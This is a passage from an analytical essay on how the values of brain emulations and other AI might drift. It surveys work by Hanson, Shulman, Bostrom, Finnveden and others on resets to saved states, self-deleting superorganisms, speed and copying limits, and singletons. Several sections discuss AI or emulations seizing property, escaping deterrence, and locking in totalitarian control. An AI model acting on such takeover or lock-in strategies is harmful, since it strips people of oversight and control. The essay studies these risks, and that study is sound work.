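Speed also raises the chance that an unlikely event happens within a calendar year, because more generations of emulations pass in that time. Caplan calculates on Econlib that if each generation had only a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's property, the chance in a calendar year would be about 40%. That assumes about a hundred generations a year. At a thousandfold speed-up, with 25 subjective years to a generation, there would be 40 generations a year and the chance would be 18%. Caplan doesn't expect this to happen, because he thinks employers would choose emulations too docile to threaten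 anyone.

If emulations ran more slowly, at five times human speed (the highest initial speed predicted in the 2026 memo), the numbers in the table would give a push of 0.5 and a spread of 2.2 after one calendar year. Forecasters would be right about the direction only 59% of the time, but they could watch for several more years before values had moved very far.

### Whether technology or drift has shaped history

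Estimates of how large the push is compared with the random changes depend partly on how one reads history. Hanson sees the history of values as a random walk with no visible limit. Garfinkel thinks that technology has changed the world far more than random changes in values have, and that values would certainly not drift arbitrarily far without new technology. He says that, to a significant extent, foragers' values changed after their technology and economy did. They did not take up farming because they had become fonder of slavery or settled life.

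Garfinkel roughly compares the two influences. The average society of 1000 AD was very different from that of 10,000 BC, and he thinks the difference would have been less than half as large without technological and economic change. He describes this as an intuitive judgement, so it is no better supported by measurement than Hanson's random walk.

Another participant in the discussion pointed out that Indians have been much more vegetarian than the Chinese for centuries, even than the southern Chinese, whose climate is closer to India's and whose crops are similar. Garfinkel accepted the example and added that Europe has been mostly Christian and the Middle East mostly Muslim for over a thousand years. But he replied that technology matters more over long enough periods, because it affects which kinds of society appear and survive.

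The period Garfinkel has in mind may be too long for emulations. Hanson expects their era to last only a year or two by the calendar, which would be one or two thousand subjective years at the speed he considers typical. Garfinkel's example of Christian Europe shows that a cultural difference can last that long. Many of the differences between an emulated society and ours could therefore still come from accidents of who founded it.

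Changes are also easier to explain afterwards than to predict. Historians can trace a path from farming to states and slavery, but no forager could have predicted it. Garfinkel says that nobody really chose or even understood the transition to the modern world as it happened. If technology is the main cause of changes in values, those changes can in principle be forecast, but forecasters still have to know what a given technology will do to people. Hanson thinks social science is now good enough to begin working this out.

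### Comparison with other AI

Hanson thinks the values of emulations would be only slightly easier to predict in practice than those of AI built from scratch, even though such AI could in principle have any values. Emulations' values would be as flexible as human values, and editing might make them more so. AI built from scratch would at first take over jobs from humans and work alongside them. Companies would test and adjust it for those roles, which should keep its values fairly human as long as people keep checking.

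Garfinkel disagrees, because human biology strongly favours certain values and an AI need not share those biases. Someone worried about future beings with very different and bad values would therefore have good reason to focus on AI. Garfinkel's argument is persuasive about how far values could eventually change. An unedited emulation might change her religion several times and still love her children, but nothing comparable guarantees what an AI will care about once its makers stop checking.

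Hanson suggests, however, that engineers might be able to store the values of other kinds of AI in a small, separate part of the system, keep spare copies, and shield those values from whatever the AI learns later. This would be hard to do with an emulation, because its values would be spread through a copied brain that its makers did not understand. If anyone learns how to build an AI with protected values, it might be more predictable after a thousand subjective years than an emulated person. Even then, the values of the whole population could shift as some kinds of AI gained power over others.

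### Hanson's later work on cultural drift

Since 2024 Hanson has often written and spoken about cultural drift among present-day humans, and his explanation of why values drift has changed. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* outlines a talk he gave in 2024. He begins by claiming that evolution between species matters more than evolution within them, and that the same is true of cultures. The world used to have many separate cultures, some of which were destroyed by famine or war. Now there are far fewer, they rarely die out, and most change happens within them.

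In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson argues that people find it hard to follow different norms from everyone around them, so bad norms disappear mainly when whole cultures fail. With few cultures and little failure, norms can drift away from what keeps a society going. Songs and gadgets can still improve, because one person can try something new and others can copy it. Hanson thinks falling birth rates are one result of this drift, and that they will soon shrink the population and eventually stop innovation, after a little more than another half-century's worth of progress at past rates. On Schons's slower schedule, emulation might not arrive before innovation stops.

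This brings Hanson closer to Garfinkel, who allowed that random drift might matter more if selection became much weaker. Hanson thinks this has already happened. On this view, older cultures that drifted too far died out, so a random walk would describe the last few centuries better than the thousands of years before them.

Hanson then asks whether emulations and other digital minds would drift in the same way. He expects much stronger selection, because copying would push wages down to subsistence and failing groups could again succumb to poverty, disease and war. The mention of disease is surprising, because he had earlier said that even poor emulations need not fall ill. He is unsure how varied their cultures would be. Cheap communication and large cities would push emulations towards a single culture, but groups might handle the change from biological to digital life differently. He sees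 no reason for their cultures to drift more or less than ours do, relative to the faster pace of everything else.

If Hanson is right about selection, a forecaster could estimate emulations' norms by asking which norms help a society survive. But low wages select among individual workers, and Hanson himself argues that norms improve only through selection among whole cultures. In his book, most emulations live in a few dense cities. Employers there could replace millions of workers in a week and still leave in place any harmful custom that all the workers shared.

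*AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, a more hopeful post, says that people seem more willing to let capitalism run the world of AI than their own, and that competition there might be strong enough to end cultural drift. Hanson says this could be prevented if people love AIs enough to protect them from the market, or fear them enough to force them to follow human culture. In the second case, digital minds would inherit whatever drift humans already suffered from. A reader asked why humans would want AI cultures to become more adaptive, when the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out.

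Hanson has since broadened his warnings, telling Faggella in *Robin Hanson* that without a radical change of course the present world order will probably collapse and give way to a more adaptive successor. In October 2026 he wrote that civilisations may go on rising and falling indefinitely unless people find a way to drive adaptation other than through mass death and fragmentation. These later arguments make his forecast of emulated values depend on how humans treat the first emulations, which will be decided during the transition his book leaves out.

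## What could be done to manage the changes

Whoever made the first emulations would have more control over the emulations' values than any employer or ruler has had over the values of ordinary people. They could choose whom to scan, restart a worker from a stored copy, or limit how fast she ran and how often she was copied. These methods would cost money and sacrifice learning, and some would mean ending enormous numbers of emulated people. Most would fail if rivals refused to use them.

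### Choosing and testing the first people

A company could start by scanning someone whose character it trusted, then test her emulation far more thoroughly than it could any living job candidate. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe how testers might examine a person if they had unlimited digital copies of her. They could hold thousands of separate conversations with her, some relaxed and some very stressful, simulate the effects of drugs, or let a copy live for years in an unusual environment. Throughout, they could monitor her brain activity for signs of lying.

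Suppose a bank gives each of 1,000 copies of an emulated cashier a staged opportunity to steal, and none of them takes it. The bank can then be about 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 would steal in that situation, which is stronger evidence than a former manager's reference could provide. But if the bank runs a million copies and each has one such opportunity, as many as 3,000 might still steal.

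The test also covers only situations the bank can stage convincingly, and real power is hard to simulate. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that even someone chosen for exceptional virtue might act unpredictably once she was far cleverer than any human and had a chance to dominate the world. He also thinks that copying a person's values may require a more accurate emulation than copying her ability to work, according to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 27*. An early emulation of an accountant could therefore do her job competently without sharing her values.

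Choosing carefully whom to scan does little good if other laboratories choose differently. Bostrom assumes that some people alive today would upload if they could, copy themselves many times and gladly give up leisure to get ahead. If laboratories scanned even a few of them, selection would make their copies common, and he sees no way to keep them all out that is both practical and ethical. He gives such measures only a supporting role.

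### Restarting workers from a saved state

Even a well-chosen emulation would begin to change as soon as she started work. Under Shulman's proposal, her employer would regularly replace her with a fresh copy of the saved state that had been tested.

A company could limit changes in its emulated workers' values by resetting them every week to a version it had tested. If random changes in values grow with the square root of time, they would be about 32 times smaller after a week than after twenty years, which is about 1,040 weeks (√1,040 ≈ 32). Changes from a steady push in one direction would be about 1,040 times smaller. Even after a thousand subjective years of weekly resets, no worker would be more than a week's experience away from the tested version.

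A company that regularly restarted its emulated workers from a saved state would lose whatever they had learned. A lawyer restarted every Monday would not remember last week's client or any law passed since her state was saved. She could read notes from earlier copies, but only as many as she could absorb in a week. Shulman suggests saving a new state once a worker has learned what a job requires. Workers' values would still drift, because the new state would include every change in values that came with the learning.

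The table compares four policies on the same invented scale as before, with a push of 0.1 and a typical random movement of 1 per subjective year.

| Policy over 20 subjective years | Most experience since the original saved state | Push | Random spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| One continuous career | 20 years | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Weekly resets to the same saved state | 1 week | 0.002 | 0.14 |
| Weekly resets, with four weeks of training added to the saved state each year | 81 weeks | 0.16 | 1.2 |
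| Each week's most productive copy becomes the next saved state | 20 years | 2.0, plus selection | 4.5 |

Four weeks of training a year would remove much of the protection, because the random spread would be more than a quarter of what a continuous career produces. The last policy is worse than having no resets, because by choosing the most productive copy each week, the company would also select for whatever attitudes had made her productive.

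A company could test each new saved state before adopting it, but it would have to compare the new state with the original, not just with the previous version. Under the policy of four weeks' training a year, a test that detected only changes greater than 1 would almost never reject a single update. After twenty updates, though, the total change would be greater than 1 about 40% of the time.

Finnveden and colleagues propose restarting the original emulation to judge its more experienced successors. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means. The original would first have to learn enough about a changed world to judge it, and its conclusions might depend on the order in which it heard the arguments. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore brief several copies of it in different ways and let them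 compare conclusions.

Where changes are random, a majority vote among copies would also help. If each of nine copies independently had a 20% chance of having drifted on some question, the chance that most of them had drifted would be 2%. Voting would not help if the same experience had pushed all nine in the same direction.

None of these checks settles which changes count as drift. An emulation who has spent ten years nursing the dying may disagree with her original about euthanasia because the work has worn her down, or because she now understands something the original does not. If the original always decides, the company will reject both kinds of change.

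### Shulman's case for superorganisms

Saved states work best with people who will accept deletion. Shulman thinks competition would favour such people even if nobody was trying to preserve values, because a group whose members would sacrifice themselves for its shared aims, which he calls a superorganism, could do more work at lower cost.

Workers get tired, bored and distracted, and they do nothing while asleep. A superorganism could reduce these losses by saving a member at her most productive moment, starting a copy from that state for each short task, and deleting the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour. In the earlier example, restarting the lawyer from a saved state cut her computing costs from $6 to $2 for each hour worked. If each fresh copy also did twice as much per hour as she does on average, an average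 hour's work would cost $1.

A superorganism could also apply Shulman's trial-and-error method to education by teaching many copies in different ways and keeping those who learned best. Some methods would work only on copies of the same person, so rivals with different founders could not use them.

Shared aims would help a superorganism profit from its discoveries. If an improved worker copied herself as often as she could, she would drive down her own wages and keep little of the gain. Ordinary companies would need patents and copyright to prevent this, and the temptation to pirate a valuable worker would be enormous. The members of a superorganism could agree to limit their numbers. Once wages barely covered the cost of computers, even a modest advantage would let its members outbid emulations who insisted on surviving. Shulman concludes that superorganisms could come to make up most of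 the emulated population in an unregulated market.

Members could accept deletion for different reasons. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that psychological continuity is what matters in survival, so a member who agreed with him might think she survived in another copy. Others might regard deletion as death but accept it for a cause. Shulman imagines a soldier who would give her life for her country a hundred million times, provided other copies carried on her projects.

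His war example shows why such people could be dangerous. Two countries have weapons so destructive that whichever strikes first will annihilate the other, but retaliation will kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. For people who care about their own survival, attacking means a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could restore its lost members from saved states as it built new computers with the spoils of war. If its population doubled every month, it would recover in a little over three months, so the threat of retaliation would no longer deter it.

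Shulman also thinks superorganisms could make peace easier to enforce. Countries hesitate to admit foreign weapons inspectors because the inspectors might be spies. Two countries run by different superorganisms could send joint teams with copies from each side. The teams would run inside a program whose code both sides could read, so neither could secretly tamper with them. Each inspector could raise the alarm independently, but only in public messages too short to contain hidden codes. The countries would regularly reset the inspectors to saved states to make them forget any military secrets they had seen.

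If enough countries joined such arrangements, they would form a singleton, a single decision-making power at the highest level. It could restrain the competition that would otherwise force everyone to accept risky changes to their minds. Shulman argues that superorganisms reduce the danger of losing values through competition but increase the danger of a singleton with bad values.

### Hanson's reply

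In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that shared values have usually held small groups together better than large ones. The parts of one brain share more aims than the members of a family do, and a team shares more than a nation. If shared values were easy to maintain and as useful as Shulman thinks, Hanson would expect large organisations to rely on them more.

He thinks shared values might be hard to maintain, because firms would struggle to find and correct differences between copies, and that maintaining them might have other drawbacks. A firm that relied on brief copies of one central version would innovate less, because the version that was best at an average of all the tasks could be worse at each task than a specialist. Evolution and culture have also long shaped people to work in loyal teams, so making them even more devoted would probably weaken something else, such as mental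 agility.

Hanson thinks that property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of the same gains. An emulation could agree before her creation that she would start with certain resources and that her life would end when she could no longer pay for it. These terms would favour people who accepted them peacefully, but would not require devotion to a group. Superorganisms would need property law anyway, to stop other copy families from stealing or enslaving their members, and applying the same law within a family would take little extra effort.

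Shulman's argument is strong for short, repetitive work, where a worker who accepts deletion would be cheaper. Hanson's contracts could provide many such workers, but his reply is weaker where no court can enforce a contract, as is usually the case between hostile countries. Joint inspection teams would be most useful there. They combine copies from different superorganisms, so they do not require the whole world to share one person's values.

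Shulman's war example assumes that superorganisms have grown to the size of countries, but his argument does not establish that they would. Hanson accepts only that emulated organisations might be somewhat larger than today's, and that workers copied from the same trained person would coordinate a little better. Hanson's forecast seems safer, although a single superorganism with an army would be enough to make the war example relevant.

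### Limits on speed, copying and editing

Governments could instead slow the changes by legally limiting how fast emulations run. An emulation's values would still change as much in each subjective year, but fewer of those years would pass before humans could respond. On the scale used above, random changes over a calendar year would have a spread of 2.2 at five times human speed, compared with 32 at a thousand times.

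A speed limit might cost employers less than a limit on copying. An hour of thinking would cost about the same at any speed, so an employer could replace one clerk running at a thousand times human speed with 200 running at five times human speed. Employers would lose more in research, where each step depends on the last and 200 people working for a year cannot match what one person learns in 200 years. A speed limit would also do little to slow selection, because employers could still replace a whole workforce in a week. To slow selection, the law would have to restrict copying, which would raise the problems of hidden computers that Hanson and Hughes debated.

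Bostrom compares two responses to editing, a ban and a tax. He wants to preserve minds that enjoy things such as friendship, humour and play for their own sake. Banning more efficient minds would sacrifice the useful work that some of them could do without threatening anyone. He prefers to tax them and subsidise the minds worth preserving. In the earlier example, an edit that cut the lawyer's computing needs by 10% saved 60 cents an hour, so a tax slightly above that would remove the advantage.

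He doubts that people would preserve such minds without government help, even if almost everyone wanted to. Each person's contribution would make a negligible difference to who existed in the distant future, so each would spend the money on something else. More efficient minds might also become powerful enough to steal from the others or to get the law changed in their favour.

Bostrom also suggests a safeguard that individuals could adopt without a government. Before editing herself, an emulation could make an unedited copy and give it the power to reverse the edit if it disapproved of the result. She would have to wait for the copy's decision, so a rival who skipped this step could get ahead.

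The same difficulty applies to every limit that only some countries adopt. Suppose restrictions reduce a country's growth rate by 10%. At today's pace, with output doubling every 15 years, an unrestricted rival of the same initial size would be about half a percent larger after a year. If economies doubled every month, the rival would be 2.3 times as large after one year and more than five times as large after two. Shulman expects other countries to either abandon their rules or risk being disarmed by the leader.

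Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution over the long run. A singleton could be a dictatorship or a world government, but he suggests that a stable alliance of leading powers, or a shared moral code that people reliably enforced, would also do. His argument would be less urgent if output doubled every few years instead of every few weeks, because countries would then have time to try ordinary treaties and correct them.

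### Using a lead to prepare

A developer well ahead of its rivals could prepare before it had to compete with them. Salamon uses the example of a four-year lead, based on how long the United States had the atomic bomb before any other country did. If emulations ran a thousand times faster than human brains, that lead would give emulated researchers four thousand subjective years to design safeguards.

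She sees other advantages in emulated researchers. They might live indefinitely, which could make them more careful about the distant future. They would also speed up whenever their computers did, so the AI programs they studied would not seem to them to run any faster. She illustrates this with Yudkowsky's joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months, a minimum that would stop dropping for researchers who sped up along with the hardware.

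A four-year lead would give the researchers four thousand years only if they ran at a thousand times human speed. At five times human speed, the highest forecast at first in the 2026 memo, they would have twenty years. Over four thousand years, the researchers' own values would also change. On the scale used above, the random spread would be about 63 and the steady push 400, so by the time the safeguards were finished, the researchers might no longer want what they had wanted at the start. Weekly resets would prevent this, but no researcher could then build on more than a week of her own thought.

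A thousand researchers working at human speed for four years would put in as many hours in total, and each would have drifted far less, with a spread of about 2. But they would make slower progress on problems that one mind has to think about for decades. A project could combine the two approaches by running a few researchers for a long time and having freshly started colleagues check their conclusions.

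### The second transition

Salamon expects emulated researchers to go on to build other AI unless someone permanently stops the research. She thinks emulations would probably improve the chance of a good outcome later, though she is not sure.

Bostrom worries that developing emulations first would mean going through two dangerous transitions, one to emulation and another to AI. If, to use invented numbers, the AI transition would carry a 20% risk of disaster if it came first and the emulation transition carries a 10% risk, emulation would be the safer route only if it reduced the later AI risk to less than about 11%. A 90% chance of surviving the first transition and an 89% chance of surviving the second give about an 80% chance of surviving both, the same as if AI came first.

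According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom gives reasons to think emulations would reduce the risk from AI developed later. Emulations would be fast and numerous, so new AI would have less of an advantage over them than over biological humans. If they were also cleverer than most people, they might be better at controlling it. The leading project could use its emulations to extend its lead and work with fewer interruptions. In his book, Bostrom imagines a six-month lead at a speed-up of 100,000, which would give emulated researchers fifty thousand years of subjective time.

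Yet the same speed would make small leads more dangerous. Bostrom notes that if research moved thousands of times faster, a project only a few days ahead of its rivals might turn a breakthrough into overwhelming power before they caught up. But rivals might also steal or copy ideas faster, which would help them keep up. He thinks emulation would probably make the AI transition safer, but he does not know whether it would lower the total risk, even leaving aside the spillover into brain-inspired AI.

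### The people who would be deleted

A company that ran 1,000 workers and reset them every week would end 52,000 copies in a subjective year. If each copy lasted only for an hour-long task, a single computer running without a break would end 8,760. Finnveden and colleagues say that frequent resets would raise severe ethical problems if applied to human minds, and Salamon acknowledges that moral objections might prevent the use of such methods.

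Whether each ending is a death depends partly on what survival requires. Someone who thinks she survives in her other copies will see only a loss of some memories, while someone who thinks each copy is a separate person will see 52,000 killings. Shulman answers that the members of a superorganism would consent. But the original would give that consent before the copy existed, and the copy might change her mind before the week was over. A company could reduce this risk by choosing people who were unlikely to object, or by training them not to, but their consent would then be weaker evidence that the practice was acceptable.

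If a company stored the copies instead of deleting them, it could restart them later. At 1 to 3 petabytes each, 52,000 complete copies would fill 52 to 156 exabytes a year. Storing only each copy's changes since the saved state might take much less space. But storage would do little for the workers if the company never restarted them.

A law against deleting emulated workers without their consent could strengthen selection for workers willing to delete themselves. Bostrom points out in his book that employers would have to support unwanted workers indefinitely if those workers insisted on staying alive. Workers who willingly deleted themselves would then become even more attractive to employers. To avoid this, lawmakers would have to make employers pay for every copy they ended, whether or not the copy agreed.

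### Making bad values permanent

The same methods could preserve either good or bad values. Shulman describes a government that staffs its army, police and civil service with billions of copies made from one tested saved state. It could assign a copy to watch each resident. It might use this power to ban weapons of mass destruction and protect a democratic constitution, or to create a permanent totalitarian state.

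*AGI and Lock-in* uses "lock-in" for an event after which far fewer futures remain likely. Its main claim is that human-level AI would make it technically possible to build institutions that pursued chosen values for millions of years, perhaps trillions. The institutions could survive local disasters by keeping copies of everything important in many places. Software that corrects copying errors could keep a stored mind unchanged, but it could not stop a running mind from changing as it learned. Preventing that would require the resets and supervision described above.

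The argument applies less directly to emulations. Finnveden and colleagues expect AI built from scratch to arrive first and to give its makers more control over its aims. They note that people care about their own happiness in particular, so copies of one person could conflict.

A tyrant would do better to copy a devoted subordinate than himself. Forethought imagines that Stalin had been able to copy himself in the 1950s and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with his copies, and thinks such a regime could have lasted indefinitely without outside interference. But each copy would have had Stalin's suspicion of rivals and his desire to rule, and only one could have been in charge.

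Reliable subordinates may matter more to a dictator than a long life. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Sandberg which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. But they also cite Caplan's view that changes of leader were by far the main source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. An emulated ruler and emulated police could be restored from saved states, so neither would need to age or change their minds.

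Forethought also argues that a government would not need perfect control from the start. Leaders who were secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, which it calls "lock-in escape velocity". This would work only if their risk of losing power also fell from one stage to the next. If the risk stayed at 10% per stage, they would have a slightly less than even chance of getting through the first seven stages, and would eventually lose power. If it started at 10% and halved at each stage, they would have about an 81% chance of never losing power.

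Even well-meaning leaders could do lasting harm by saving minds and reusing them. Forethought suggests that moral progress may depend on new generations who do not simply inherit their elders' views. If Americans in 1850 had been able to save the minds of their judges and restart them for every case, the country might still have judges who accepted slavery. A future society could make the same mistake about something that almost everyone now considers harmless.

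Finnveden and colleagues suggest protecting only a few things, such as basic rights, while leaving society open to change through voting or moral reflection. Some protection may be necessary, because a society that can change in any direction can also come under a tyrant's permanent rule. But emulations would make voting harder to protect. Copies of one person could become a majority within hours unless the law limited copying or counted votes differently.

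Hanson doubts that people are close to being able to stop value drift, and for now he regards it as a possibly regrettable fact of life. He understands why someone very worried about drift might want a world government, but he thinks attempting one now would be too difficult and dangerous. His view is compatible with that of Finnveden and colleagues, who ask what future technology would make possible, not what anyone could do today. He also allows that people may someday coordinate well enough to prevent drift, and by then many of the people deciding which values to keep might themselves be emulations.
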